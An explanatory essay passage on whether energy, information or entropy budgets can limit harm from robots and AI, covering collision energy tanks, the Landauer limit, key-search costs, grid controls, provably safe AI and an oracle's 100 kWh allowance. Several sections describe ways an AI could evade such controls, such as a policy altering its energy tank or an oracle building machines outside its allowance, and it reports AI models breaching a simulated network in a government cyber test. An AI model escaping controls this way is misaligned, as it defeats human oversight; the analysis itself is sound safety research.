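The standard converts its energy limits into speed limits, which here were 0.29 and 0.37 metres per second. The simulated arm could mostly go faster than these without exceeding the energy limit. But near the end it had to go slower than 0.37 metres per second, because the movement of its joints had already used up the 2.5 joules. An arm that obeyed only the speed limit would have carried too much energy. Benzi and colleagues leave the proof for changing limits to future work. A tightening limit is the difficult case. If the arm is carrying 2.5 joules when the chest becomes nearest, it is 0.9 joules over the new limit, and cutting off the motors would only let it coast.

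Whether the person can move away also matters. A free hand recoils, and the standard gives it an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms could strike it with about 5.4 joules before the flesh stored more than 0.52 joules. If the hand is flat against a table, all the energy goes into the flesh, and the limit for sustained contact is 0.13 joules, about one-fortieth of the 5.4 joules for a free hand. A 2026 review by Zanella and colleagues finds that the standard does not explicitly model trapped body parts and may underestimate the risk. A robot with a budget of 1.6 joules, acceptable for a brief blow to the chest, could press a person against a wall with about 280 newtons, twice the limit for sustained force.

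A sharp tool can injure someone with much less energy than a blunt one, so one remedy is to limit energy per unit of area. ISO's draft standard for machinery in general, *Safety of machinery*, sets a limit of 0.18 joules per square centimetre for its mildest category of impact.

If a robot cannot detect which part of a person it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for a collision with the face. For a common research arm, the review calculates that limit as 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the person could be trapped. With reliable sensing of people and their surroundings, the same arm could sometimes move more than ten times as fast. The extra speed is safe only if the perception system is right, so a designer who allows it gives up some of the independence that made the tank attractive.

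### What the guarantee assumes

The tank's guarantee holds whatever the controller does, provided the energy delivered is measured accurately. According to Zanella, Palli and colleagues, this measurement can be exact if the motor's torque stays constant during each control step and the position sensor sits on the motor. The energy delivered is then the torque multiplied by the angle turned, so a torque of 2 newton-metres through 0.1 radians delivers 0.2 joules, however long the step lasts. If the torque reading is 10 per cent too low, a 4-joule tank lets out about 4.4 joules. A frozen position sensor is much worse, because the software calculates that the arm is not moving and deducts nothing from the tank.

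The meter also has to cover every torque. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (Cao and Tang, 2026) describes a controller that adds four torques. One cancels gravity and drives the planned motion, and the others correct the hand's position, turn the hand, and adjust the arm's posture. Cao and Tang note that limiting only the correction would not keep the total torque within bounds. Similarly, a tank that metered only the correction would miss any work done by the other torques. The policy must also be unable to change the tank's code or obtain extra top-ups, so the tank should run on hardware that the policy cannot write to.

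Even a perfect meter on the motors doesn't measure energy that the robot releases from other sources. A 5-kilogram load held one metre above the floor has 49 joules of gravitational energy, and opening the gripper to release it takes almost no energy. Cutting off all the motors when the energy tank is empty could also make the arm drop the load, so the designer needs brakes or a separate way to hold the load up.

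The guarantee covers only harm done through the mechanical port. It does not limit burns from a separately powered soldering iron in the gripper, or what happens after the robot opens a gas valve or types a command. Pressing a computer key takes about 0.002 joules, so 4 joules are enough for about 2,000 keystrokes, not counting the energy needed to move the arm.

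## Information: what it costs in energy and what harm it can do

A keystroke takes 0.002 joules, nearly all of which goes into moving the key. The character it enters is eight bits of information, and erasing eight bits releases at least 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, nearly 10¹⁷ times less than the keystroke takes. Because this minimum exists, capping a computer's energy supply can in principle limit what it does to the world. A cap can rule out one type of attack on encrypted data, which needs a prohibitive amount of energy. But it is hardly an obstacle to most information-driven harm, meaning harm whose size depends on the content of a signal and not on the energy the signal carries.

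### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, explained why erasing information releases heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 without checking which it held.

1. Before the reset, the cell could be in either of two states, so its entropy is k_B ln 2.
2. After the reset, it can be in only one state, so its entropy is zero.
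3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings gain at least k_B ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by taking in heat of at least k_BT ln 2.

This amount of heat is the Landauer limit, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Erasing a megabyte, or 8 million bits, releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, the energy of about 60,000 photons of green light. At this limit, the sealed device with 50 kilojoules could erase 2 × 10²⁴ bytes, roughly ten times the data that forecasters expected the world to create in 2025.

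Antoine Bérut and his colleagues tested the limit in 2012 with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat released from a recording of the bead's path. Slower erasures released less heat, and as the cycles lengthened to tens of seconds the average approached k_BT ln 2. Single runs sometimes released less than this, which the limit allows because it applies to averages. The bead also occasionally ended up on the wrong side, and an erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum. If it fails one time in ten, the minimum is 53% of k_BT ln 2.

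Computers need erasures that are both fast and reliable, and those take more energy than the Landauer limit. If a barrier of one electronvolt separates the two states of a memory cell, about one random thermal jolt in 6 × 10¹⁶ is strong enough to cross it. Engineers who estimate practical limits for ordinary computers therefore often assume about one electronvolt per bit, 56 times the Landauer limit.

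Present chips use far more energy than either figure. Nvidia's B200, a common chip in AI data centres in 2025 and 2026, draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At that rate, each operation takes 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly 80 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. An operation can discard many bits, but even if each discarded 100, the chip would use about 800,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, chips would take about 50 years to reach that minimum, or about 35 to reach one electronvolt per bit.

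### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. According to Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, an operation can avoid releasing heat only if it maps different states to different states. An AND gate does not meet this condition because it outputs 0 for three of the four input combinations, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. With random inputs, it loses 1.19 bits on average. A gate that outputs its inputs along with the answer loses no information.

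Such gates soon fill the memory with intermediate results, and erasing those would release the heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way round this. The computer runs the program, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards to return everything except the copy to its starting state. In principle, then, a computation of any length has no minimum energy per step. In practice a reversible computer has to run slowly to waste little energy, and it still has to erase bits whenever it corrects an error. Nobody has built one that can compete with ordinary chips.

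The energy a computing step requires depends on which machines an adversary can build, so in a safety proof it counts as a barrier, like the repulsion that keeps water from exploding.

### Limits on speed and memory

Two further limits hold for reversible computers as well. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level can change into a completely distinguishable state at most

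4E/h

times a second, where h is Planck's constant. One joule allows 6 × 10³³ changes a second. The energy is still there afterwards, so, like a catalyst, it limits only how fast the changes happen.

Jacob Bekenstein used the physics of black holes in 1981 to limit how much information fits into a given space. A system that fits in a sphere of radius R and has total energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

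2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. For a 200-gram phone that fits in a sphere with a radius of 8 centimetres, this comes to 4 × 10⁴¹ bits. A phone with a terabyte of storage holds 8 × 10¹² bits, so the looseness ratio is about 5 × 10²⁸. Neither limit would stop a phone from doing anything that its owner might worry about.

### Equal costs, unequal effects

On 13 January 2018, a state employee in Hawaii sent a false alert to mobile phones across the islands, warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The alert ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Many people ran for shelter, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction. Without the word "NOT" and the space after it, the alert would have been 32 bits shorter and far less frightening. Replacing "NOT" with three other letters would not have changed the energy needed to send the alert.

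The minimum energy for storing, sending or erasing a message depends on its length, the temperature and the noise, but not on its meaning. An operator can tell a dam to "OPEN" or "SHUT" its gates using the same energy. For commands of equal length, the energy needed does not rise with the harm they do, so an energy budget does not cap that harm. The same is true of the valve that can suffocate either one person or fifty.

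A short message can cause great harm, so a designer cannot rescue the cap by assuming that greater harm needs a longer message. A short command can start a long program that is already on the receiving computer, and an order to carry out an existing plan can be a single word. A computer worm is a stronger counterexample because it copies itself. Its author supplies the energy for the first copy, and the owners of the infected machines pay for the electricity used to make the rest.

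The receiver supplies the energy in all these cases. An engineer guarding against sparks can list the nearby stores of energy that a spark could release, but a similar list for a message would have to include every machine and person that might act on it. For example, a worker who obeys a forged instruction uses energy from food, which safety engineers don't budget for.

### The Binance theft

Some harms release no energy. Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that hackers robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on or about 29 October 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, puts the loss at more than $6.3 billion and reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group. Blockchain security experts estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen by early November. Binance closed for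 several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves.

The thieves used automated software to move the money through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. If each transaction took 250 bytes, they would total 10 megabytes, and erasing that much data releases at least 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The real computers used far more energy, but the amount of data a transfer needs does not increase with the sum, whether it is $6 or $6 billion.

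A budget in coins would have limited the theft much better than one in joules. On a typical blockchain, a transfer creates no new coins and no account can go below zero, so a thief can take no more from a wallet than it holds. These are the same sum and floor assumptions as before, but software enforces them instead of physics. If an exchange keeps 98% of its coins under keys that no online system can use, a purely online attack can steal at most the other 2%. A panic could still lower the price of the coins that nobody stole, and the cap does not limit that loss. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, credited American agencies with preventing a significant drop in the price of Bitcoin.

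Stolen secrets have no comparable total. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the copy can itself be copied just as well. The owner may not notice any loss.

### Searching for a key

The strongest argument that energy limits the harm done with information comes from cryptography. Suppose an attacker has an encrypted file and can read it only by trying every possible key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The table shows the energy needed to try them all. The third column assumes that each try erases only one bit, which is very generous to the attacker. The last column assumes that each try takes 15 trillionths of a joule, about what a good Bitcoin-mining chip uses for one guess.

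| Key length | Possible keys | Energy at the Landauer limit | Energy with a mining chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0002 J | 1 MJ |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁸ J | 5 × 10²⁷ J |
| 256 bits | 10⁷⁷ | 3 × 10⁵⁶ J | 2 × 10⁶⁶ J |

The 56-bit keys of a 1977 American government encryption standard were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found one in under three days. Searching all 128-bit keys would take the ideal computer about 270 terawatt-hours, roughly the electricity Spain generates in a year. Mining chips would use as much energy as humanity does in about 8 million years. For 256-bit keys, the ideal computer would need nearly 3 trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime, and cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space would reduce this only about a hundredfold.

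An attacker could avoid the Landauer limit with a reversible computer, which can step through the keys without erasing anything. The much weaker Margolus–Levitin limit would then apply. One joule would in principle be enough for 2¹²⁸ steps in about 16 hours. Even with the rest energy of a kilogram of matter, 2²⁵⁶ steps would take 7 × 10¹⁸ years, about 500 million times the age of the universe.

A quantum computer could also search with fewer steps. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method from 1996, finds a 128-bit key in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps. If each step erased one bit, the whole search would use 0.05 joules at the Landauer limit. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run a search this large. A 256-bit key would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is one reason cautious cryptographers prefer the longer key.

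All these figures apply only to attacks that try keys one by one, so they don't show how hard a cipher is to break by other methods. In the substitution ciphers that newspapers print as puzzles, each letter stands for another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Trying them all with mining chips would take 6 × 10¹⁵ joules, the energy of nearly 100 Hiroshima bombs. Readers solve these puzzles with a pencil by looking for the most common letters.

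Modern ciphers are much better, but people trust them because many clever people have tried and failed to find a shortcut to breaking them. AI has begun to change that. Researchers testing unreleased models at two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

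The assumption that attackers could only use exhaustive search against the affected systems would have been false from the start, so a safety proof that relied on it would have failed even if its arithmetic about the Sun was correct. An attacker can also steal a key of any length. Binance initially traced its loss to an engineer's compromised laptop and later found further points of breach.

### Electricity as a brake on AI

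Energy might still limit how much AI can do, even if it does not limit the effect of a single message. Supporters of energy-linked governance want to use the electricity grid to impose such a limit. A large AI data centre needs hundreds of megawatts, and therefore transformers, a grid connection and permits, which are hard to hide or move. Governments could require its operator to disclose what runs there and for whom, make extra power conditional on safety audits, and prepare to cut the supply in an emergency. In *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, Horn, an electricity specialist, argues that the grid offers quick wins for AI safety because governments already regulate it heavily.

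There are precedents for treating computing as a special type of load. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining. With two hours' notice, it can make those customers cut demand to 5% of their recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year.

Supporters present these measures as one of several layers of defence and concede that they would be weak against AI that is cheap, hidden or abroad. How serious this weakness is depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter,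 and slows to 32% a quarter after two years.

If energy use fell as fast as price, a regulator who wanted to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to cut the electricity ration by a factor of 13 every year. After two years, a task that had needed a 100-megawatt data centre would need about 0.6 megawatts. Energy use may well fall more slowly, since prices also include profit. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition lowers the price.

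Other ways of measuring give a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that the adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' use of tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for) grew faster than the price of each token fell. This is good evidence that total spending on AI, and probably its electricity use, will not collapse. It is less reassuring about any one fixed capability, because a buyer who wants only last year's performance can use last year's method or a cheaper one.

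That buyer may not need a data centre. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Such a card draws around 500 watts, too little for a grid operator to notice.

A recent hacking test shows that a dangerous task can take little electricity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes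 and cost about $50. The models' safeguards were switched off, they faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real attack on a similar network could cost more.

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $168 buys at most 1,680 kilowatt-hours, about what an average American home uses in two months. The true figure is probably lower, because the price of using a model also covers chips and staff. If electricity made up 25% of the price, Horn's estimate of its share of data-centre costs, the run would have used 420 kilowatt-hours. Even 1,680 kilowatt-hours averages only 109 kilowatts over the 15.4 hours, so a 100-megawatt data centre could power about 900 such attacks at once. Metering the data centre's electricity would not distinguish these attacks from the same amount of computing used to repair the networks.

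An energy limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent nearly all useful AI. The human brain is a benchmark for how low the limit would have to be. It runs on about 20 watts, and people have planned wars and bank robberies using only their brains. Some writers on AI argue that the brain is close to the best efficiency that conventional computers can reach. Even if they are right, a one-megawatt data centre would use as much power as 50,000 brains.

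Grid controls could be more useful against projects that need a whole data centre for months, such as training a new frontier model. Governments could also use them to locate large sites before an emergency. Both are good reasons to consider grid controls, but neither use would cap harm.

### A budget for knowledge

A designer could instead limit what an agent knows about its target. Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit of this type for controllers, by which they mean any device that acts on a system. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller observes first, like a thermostat. If H is the uncertainty about the system's state, measured as entropy in bits, then

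ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

Here ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction any open-loop controller could achieve, and I is the mutual information between the system and the controller after the controller has observed the system. Each bit of mutual information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. The result resembles the Sagawa–Ueda limit on work, but it contains no temperature or energy.

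Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller cannot detect the switch's position, it cannot make either position more likely, because flipping the switch leaves the odds unchanged. A controller that can detect the position gains one bit of information and can ensure that the switch ends up off, which removes one bit of uncertainty.

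The proof is itself a conservation argument. Touchette and Lloyd treat the system, the controller and the environment as one closed system, whose entropy stays constant if one keeps track of every detail. If B stands for the controller and environment together, this gives

fall in system's entropy = rise in B's entropy − final correlation + initial correlation

where each correlation is the mutual information between the system and B. An open-loop controller starts with no correlation. A closed-loop controller starts with I bits of it, and this is its whole advantage.

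The limit matters for systems that are hard to control. If a chaotic system doubles the uncertainty about its state at every step, and the available actions do nothing to counter this, a controller must learn at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes an extension of the analysis to more general measures of cost, and applies information theory to reducing drag in a turbulent flow. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd trace the idea back to James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which sorts gas molecules by speed.

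The theorem covers a single action, but a real agent acts many times. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the version for several steps as very weak. The sum of the information used at each step is a guaranteed limit on the total reduction in entropy for only some strategies. Others can exceed this limit, because a controller that remembers earlier measurements can use them again later.

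A more serious problem with using the theorem to cap harm is that entropy measures how many outcomes remain possible, regardless of how bad they are. Picking one person out of everybody alive takes 33 bits, whether to send them a prize or to kill them, while choosing whether to open or shut a dam gate takes one bit. Many disasters also increase entropy. A warehouse can burn down in far more ways than it can stay intact, so an arsonist doesn't need to reduce uncertainty about where each box ends up, and the theorem sets no limit on the fire.

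A simple inequality shows when a shortage of information does protect people. Suppose that an agent with no information about its target could cause a certain harm with probability at most p. If it then receives a message of k bits, its chance of success is at most

2ᵏ × p

This is because the agent could guess the message at random instead of receiving it. It would guess correctly with probability 1/2ᵏ and then do as well as if it had been told. Its chance without any information, which by assumption is at most p, is therefore at least 1/2ᵏ of its chance with the message.

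If a safe has a six-digit code and allows one attempt, the probability p that a blind guess succeeds is one in a million. A thief who receives 10 bits about the code succeeds at most about one time in a thousand. At the dam, an agent with no information can choose randomly between "OPEN" and "SHUT" and cause a disaster half the time. An information budget is therefore useful only where a blind attempt would almost certainly fail. Designers can create such conditions, for example with long random passwords and a limit on the number of guesses.

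An information budget would also have to count what the agent already knows. A language model whose weights fill a terabyte could hold up to 8 trillion bits about the world before it observes anything, and its training data may have included the manual for a dam. Metering new inputs does not help much if the model already has the harmful knowledge. Metering can still help protect a fresh random password, because the model cannot have learned the password in advance.

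### Cognitive work

Some AI safety researchers hope for a more general budget based on "cognitive work", their term for directed changes in the world's information that would be unlikely to happen by chance. On this view, a data centre running AI models supplies cognitive work much as a power station supplies physical work. A trained model's weights resemble a boulder at the top of a hill, since both are improbable arrangements that took effort to produce and can have large effects when someone uses them. One hope is that threatening humanity takes some minimum amount of cognitive work, perhaps far more than ordinary jobs do. If so, society could allow enough for those jobs while staying below that minimum.

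Critics reply that physical work is a useful concept because thermodynamics has laws about it, and they ask what the equivalent laws for optimisation would be. They also point out that the amount of optimisation is a poor measure of its effect. A model trained on random labels may take as much computing as one trained on real data, and its weights are just as finely adjusted, but it is useless, while the other could transform an industry.

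Supporters answer that information theory provides the laws. Energy can do work only if something connects it to the object to be moved, and a model can likewise reduce someone's uncertainty only if its contents bear on their question. The model with random labels fails this test. If a student has no idea which of four answers to a chemistry question is right and a model correctly rules out two, it has supplied one bit. This is a fair reply to the example, but it makes the quantity depend on the question and the person asking, so nobody could determine it from the model in advance. Supporters acknowledge they do not yet know how to measure cognitive work in general.

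The link between information and physical energy is real but too weak to be useful here. A training run that used 50 gigawatt-hours to produce a terabyte of weights would have used about 10²² times the Landauer limit for setting that much memory. Counting bits of useful output would track influence more closely but would still leave out the stakes. A model that narrows four chemicals down to two has done one bit of cognitive work, whether the person asking wants a medicine or a poison.

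## Proposals to bound AI systems by energy or entropy

Although energy budgets barely limit what a message can do, several researchers have proposed physical limits as a foundation for AI safety. Some want to prove that a machine cannot do certain things, whatever software it runs. Others have suggested giving an AI an energy allowance, or penalizing it for the energy it uses or the entropy it produces. The proofs are realistic for some physical harms, but the allowances and penalties have problems that nobody has solved, even in theory.

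### Matter and free energy as power

Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, asks what it would take to stop a harmful autonomous system that has already gained resources. He compares it to a forest fire, which feeds on a store of free energy and is easy to put out only while it is small. In an unrestrained conflict, only the laws of physics limit what each side can do, so he measures power by the matter and free energy a side controls. A side with too little of either can neither attack nor defend itself. A side with a large enough multiple of its opponent's resources will win, but there seems to be an intermediate range in which the weaker side can hold out for a long time.

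If the enforcers need k times the resources of a harmful system, they have to keep every such system below 1/k of their own. If k is 10, enforcers who control a gigawatt could cope with an opponent that has less than 100 megawatts. Nobody knows the value of k. Omohundro expects safe systems to need more resources than harmful ones to keep pace with them, because harmful ones don't have to follow safety rules.

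The same resources also give a system more capability as technology improves. Omohundro cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a one-millimetre cube, which would draw a kilowatt and perform 10¹⁹ operations a second. That is more than 2,000 times what Nvidia's B200 chip does with the same power, although the operations are not quite comparable. Nobody has built the cube, but if somebody did, a one-kilowatt limit chosen for present chips would be far too high.

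*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses limits on power, memory and bandwidth to rule out an AI whose capability becomes infinite in a finite time. The argument starts from an inequality for capability I:

dI/dt ≤ φ(t) × Φ(I)

Here φ is what the physical limits allow at time t, and Φ describes how much existing capability speeds up further improvement. If φ is bounded and Φ grows no faster than capability I, capability stays finite at every moment. If Φ(I) = I², capability that starts at 1, with φ at 1 per year, could become infinite after a year. The power cap helps to determine φ, but no conservation law determines Φ. The guarantee is also very loose, because it would permit an AI whose capability doubled every week and so grew by a factor of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ in a year.

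### Making harm provably impossible

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro start from the premise that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Under their plan, dangerous machines such as DNA synthesisers, military drones and AI chips would run only programs that come with a proof of good behaviour. AI would search for the proofs, and a very simple program would check them; one existing checker has about 300 lines of code. They want running an unproved program on this hardware to be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

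In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics". He also proposed banning human-level AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for new drugs. According to a later essay, also called *Provably Safe AI*, a larger group broadened the plan into guaranteed-safe AI in May 2024.

The comparison with perpetual motion suits a battery better than a chip, because an attacker can tamper with a chip but cannot get round the conservation of energy. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an adversary who expends enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. They propose that the hardware erase its secret keys when it detects tampering, leaving the attacker with a useless machine. An attacker who only wants to disable the machine could exploit this by triggering the erasure.

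Omohundro has since given an example of an attack that needs no tools. In a "Rowhammer" attack, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighboring cells, and it can use this to extract secret keys. An error-free proof that the software keeps its keys secret could still fail, because it assumes that memory cells hold their values. The chip would stay within its energy budget throughout the attack.

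Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a safety proof must have a flaw. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation fitting a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. They reason that if there is no proof of safety, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But the theorem shows only that the assumptions permit an unsafe case, which need not be the real one. For example, someone who knows only that a sealed device holds 50 kilojoules can't prove that it won't scald anyone, because some such devices contain heaters. This one may not, and an inspector who opened it and found no heater could add that fact to the assumptions.

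### Limits built into hardware

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reaches physical limits by arguing that software rules will always be incomplete. Let O record whether an action is really harmful, and let S be what the specification implies about it. Young's claim is that

I(O; S) < H(O)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about harm and I(O; S) is how much of it the specification removes. Suppose half of all actions are harmful and the specification classifies 90% of actions correctly, with errors equally common both ways. It then supplies 0.53 bits of the 1 bit needed. Information theory alone would allow the two sides to be equal. The strict inequality comes from Young's assumption that harm depends partly on things outside the specification, which is plausible for an AI that acts in the open world but less so for a machine with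 one simple job.

Young also proves that checking whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning is NP-complete in a simplified form, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and cases that matter in practice may be easier.

Young therefore wants hardware to limit a robot's speed, force and reach, whatever state its software is in. The limits are modeled on a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, and no argument can stop it from tripping. They would define what the robot "can't" do, while software would still handle what it "should" do.

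Such a limit still has to suit the harm it is meant to prevent. A 16-ampere household breaker protects the wiring, but a tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill, so the breaker does little for a person who touches a live wire. Young's framework is still conceptual. Future work has to establish which limits on existing robots inspectors could verify physically, and whether a hardware limit would make the software easier to check.

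*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a more general notion of safety, based on conserved quantities rather than on a system's architecture or the meaning of its programs. Such a limit would hold whatever software the system ran, but it would apply equally to a harmful message and a harmless one of the same length.

### Whether anyone has the models

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

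The critics think proofs about living things are much harder still. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, they argue, one would have to simulate years of activity in a body of 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. The simulation would also need initial measurements of the body, and a map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even a perfect proof would apply to a design on paper, and somebody would have to show that the physical machine matched it.

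Omohundro replies that simulation is only one way to prove things about a system. Another is to bound its behaviour, as conservation of energy bounds the motion of a mass on a spring. A sceptic offered to bet against some of his proposed projects, in one case because AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice. Omohundro declined the bet but answered that a proof needs only a range that is certain to contain the result and does not overlap the unsafe range.

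This answer works well for harms that depend on a quantity somebody can bound. For example, a proof that a machine cannot crush a person needs a threshold for injury, but no simulation of the person's cells. The answer does not help with a new virus. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI say that their proposal for DNA synthesis machines is narrower than critics suppose, because it only requires proving that a machine never makes certain known pathogens. That seems feasible, but the proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list. Energy caps also face the objection that the physical machine may differ from the one described in the proof, although a battery is far easier to inspect than a chip with billions of transistors.

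Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes similar criticisms in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters overclaim. He argues that even a small language model has far too many parameters for existing tools to verify usefully, and that if a proof includes a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather supporters spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why. He says the proposal for DNA machines would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

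Hatfield-Dodds's point about world models applies to an energy cap, though his point about parameters does not, since the cap does not involve them. Listing every store of energy in a room is the kind of work he recommends, and a proof that leaves out a gas cylinder gives no guarantee. He also doubts that developers can keep an AI safe by using it only as a tool, because a user can ask it for the next action, pass the answer to a robot and repeat. An energy cap has an advantage here because the loop adds no energy to the robot's battery.

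### How far known physics reaches

Omohundro's argument depends on our knowing the laws of physics well enough. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known theory covers everything in ordinary experience. It does not cover extreme gravity, such as that near black holes, or particles with energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts, the highest that accelerators have explored thoroughly. A powerful AI might look for loopholes in those conditions, but Omohundro says known physics also bounds the time and energy it would need to reach them.

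A bound on total energy would not be enough to prove that a small robot cannot leave the range of known physics. An energy of 10¹¹ electronvolts is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules, and a keystroke takes about 125,000 times as much. Giving 10¹¹ electronvolts to one particle is difficult, though. The Large Hadron Collider needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to reach 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts. The proof would therefore depend on nobody being able to build a powerful enough accelerator inside the robot. Leaving the range of known physics may also have mild consequences. In 1991 physicists detected a cosmic ray particle with 3.2 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, or about 51 joules, and such particles have always struck the atmosphere.

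One participant in the same online discussion offered to bet, at high odds, that at least one everyday experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands. Nobody can calculate how water freezes from the fundamental equations, so a conflict between the equations and the real behaviour of water could go unnoticed. Scientists may also notice some of a theory's errors only after they have found a better theory. Another participant replied that two very different measurements of the strength of electromagnetism agree to one part in 100 million, and that a new effect large enough to change how water behaves would almost certainly disturb such measurements. A third said that settling this question would not overcome the limitations of formal verification, because verification relies on many abstractions and approximations.

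An energy cap depends much less on the outcome of this dispute than a simulation would. It relies on conservation of energy, which physicists have tested directly, and does not require anyone to calculate how water freezes. An unknown store of energy, such as the one in uranium before 1938, would be a more serious problem.

### An allowance of 100 kilowatt-hours

The other approach is to instruct the AI to limit its energy use. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, asked an online forum for questions that would be safe to ask an "oracle", a powerful AI that only answers questions. In the resulting thread, *safe questions to ask an oracle*, one participant suggested telling it to answer while "consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total)". That is 360 megajoules, the energy released by 86 kilograms of TNT.

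Another participant objected that energy is never created or destroyed and tends to spread out, so "consumed" has no meaning until somebody defines a boundary. The designer could draw the boundary around the oracle's computer and put a meter on the plug. This would be precise and easy to enforce, but it would not count the energy people use when they act on the answer.

A wide boundary is no better. If all the energy its answer redirects counts against the oracle's allowance, one person who drives 150 kilometres because of that answer will burn about 10 litres of petrol and use up nearly the whole allowance. All the later effects of that journey would count too. The participant concluded that every simple rule either leaves obvious loopholes or counts against the AI a large part of all the energy it could ever affect. That total would not be a useful measure of the harm. *Thermodynamic Limits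 of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that comparisons of AI efficiency are meaningful only if everybody states the boundary, the period and what they count.

A hundred kilowatt-hours is also a lot of energy. Participants pointed out that the oracle could use it to reorganise much of the world, or to build another machine to do the work. Drexler has a design for a factory that would use 1.3 kilowatts to make a kilogram of precisely built material an hour. If it worked, the allowance would be enough to make about 77 kilograms, and the new machines could then draw on energy outside the allowance.

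One participant worried about an infinite regress, because the AI would have to use energy to check that it had stayed within its limit, and more energy to check the check. Another replied that one can calculate in advance the most energy that many kinds of search will use. A meter with a cut-off switch also solves this problem, since the AI does not need to check anything.

### Penalising entropy

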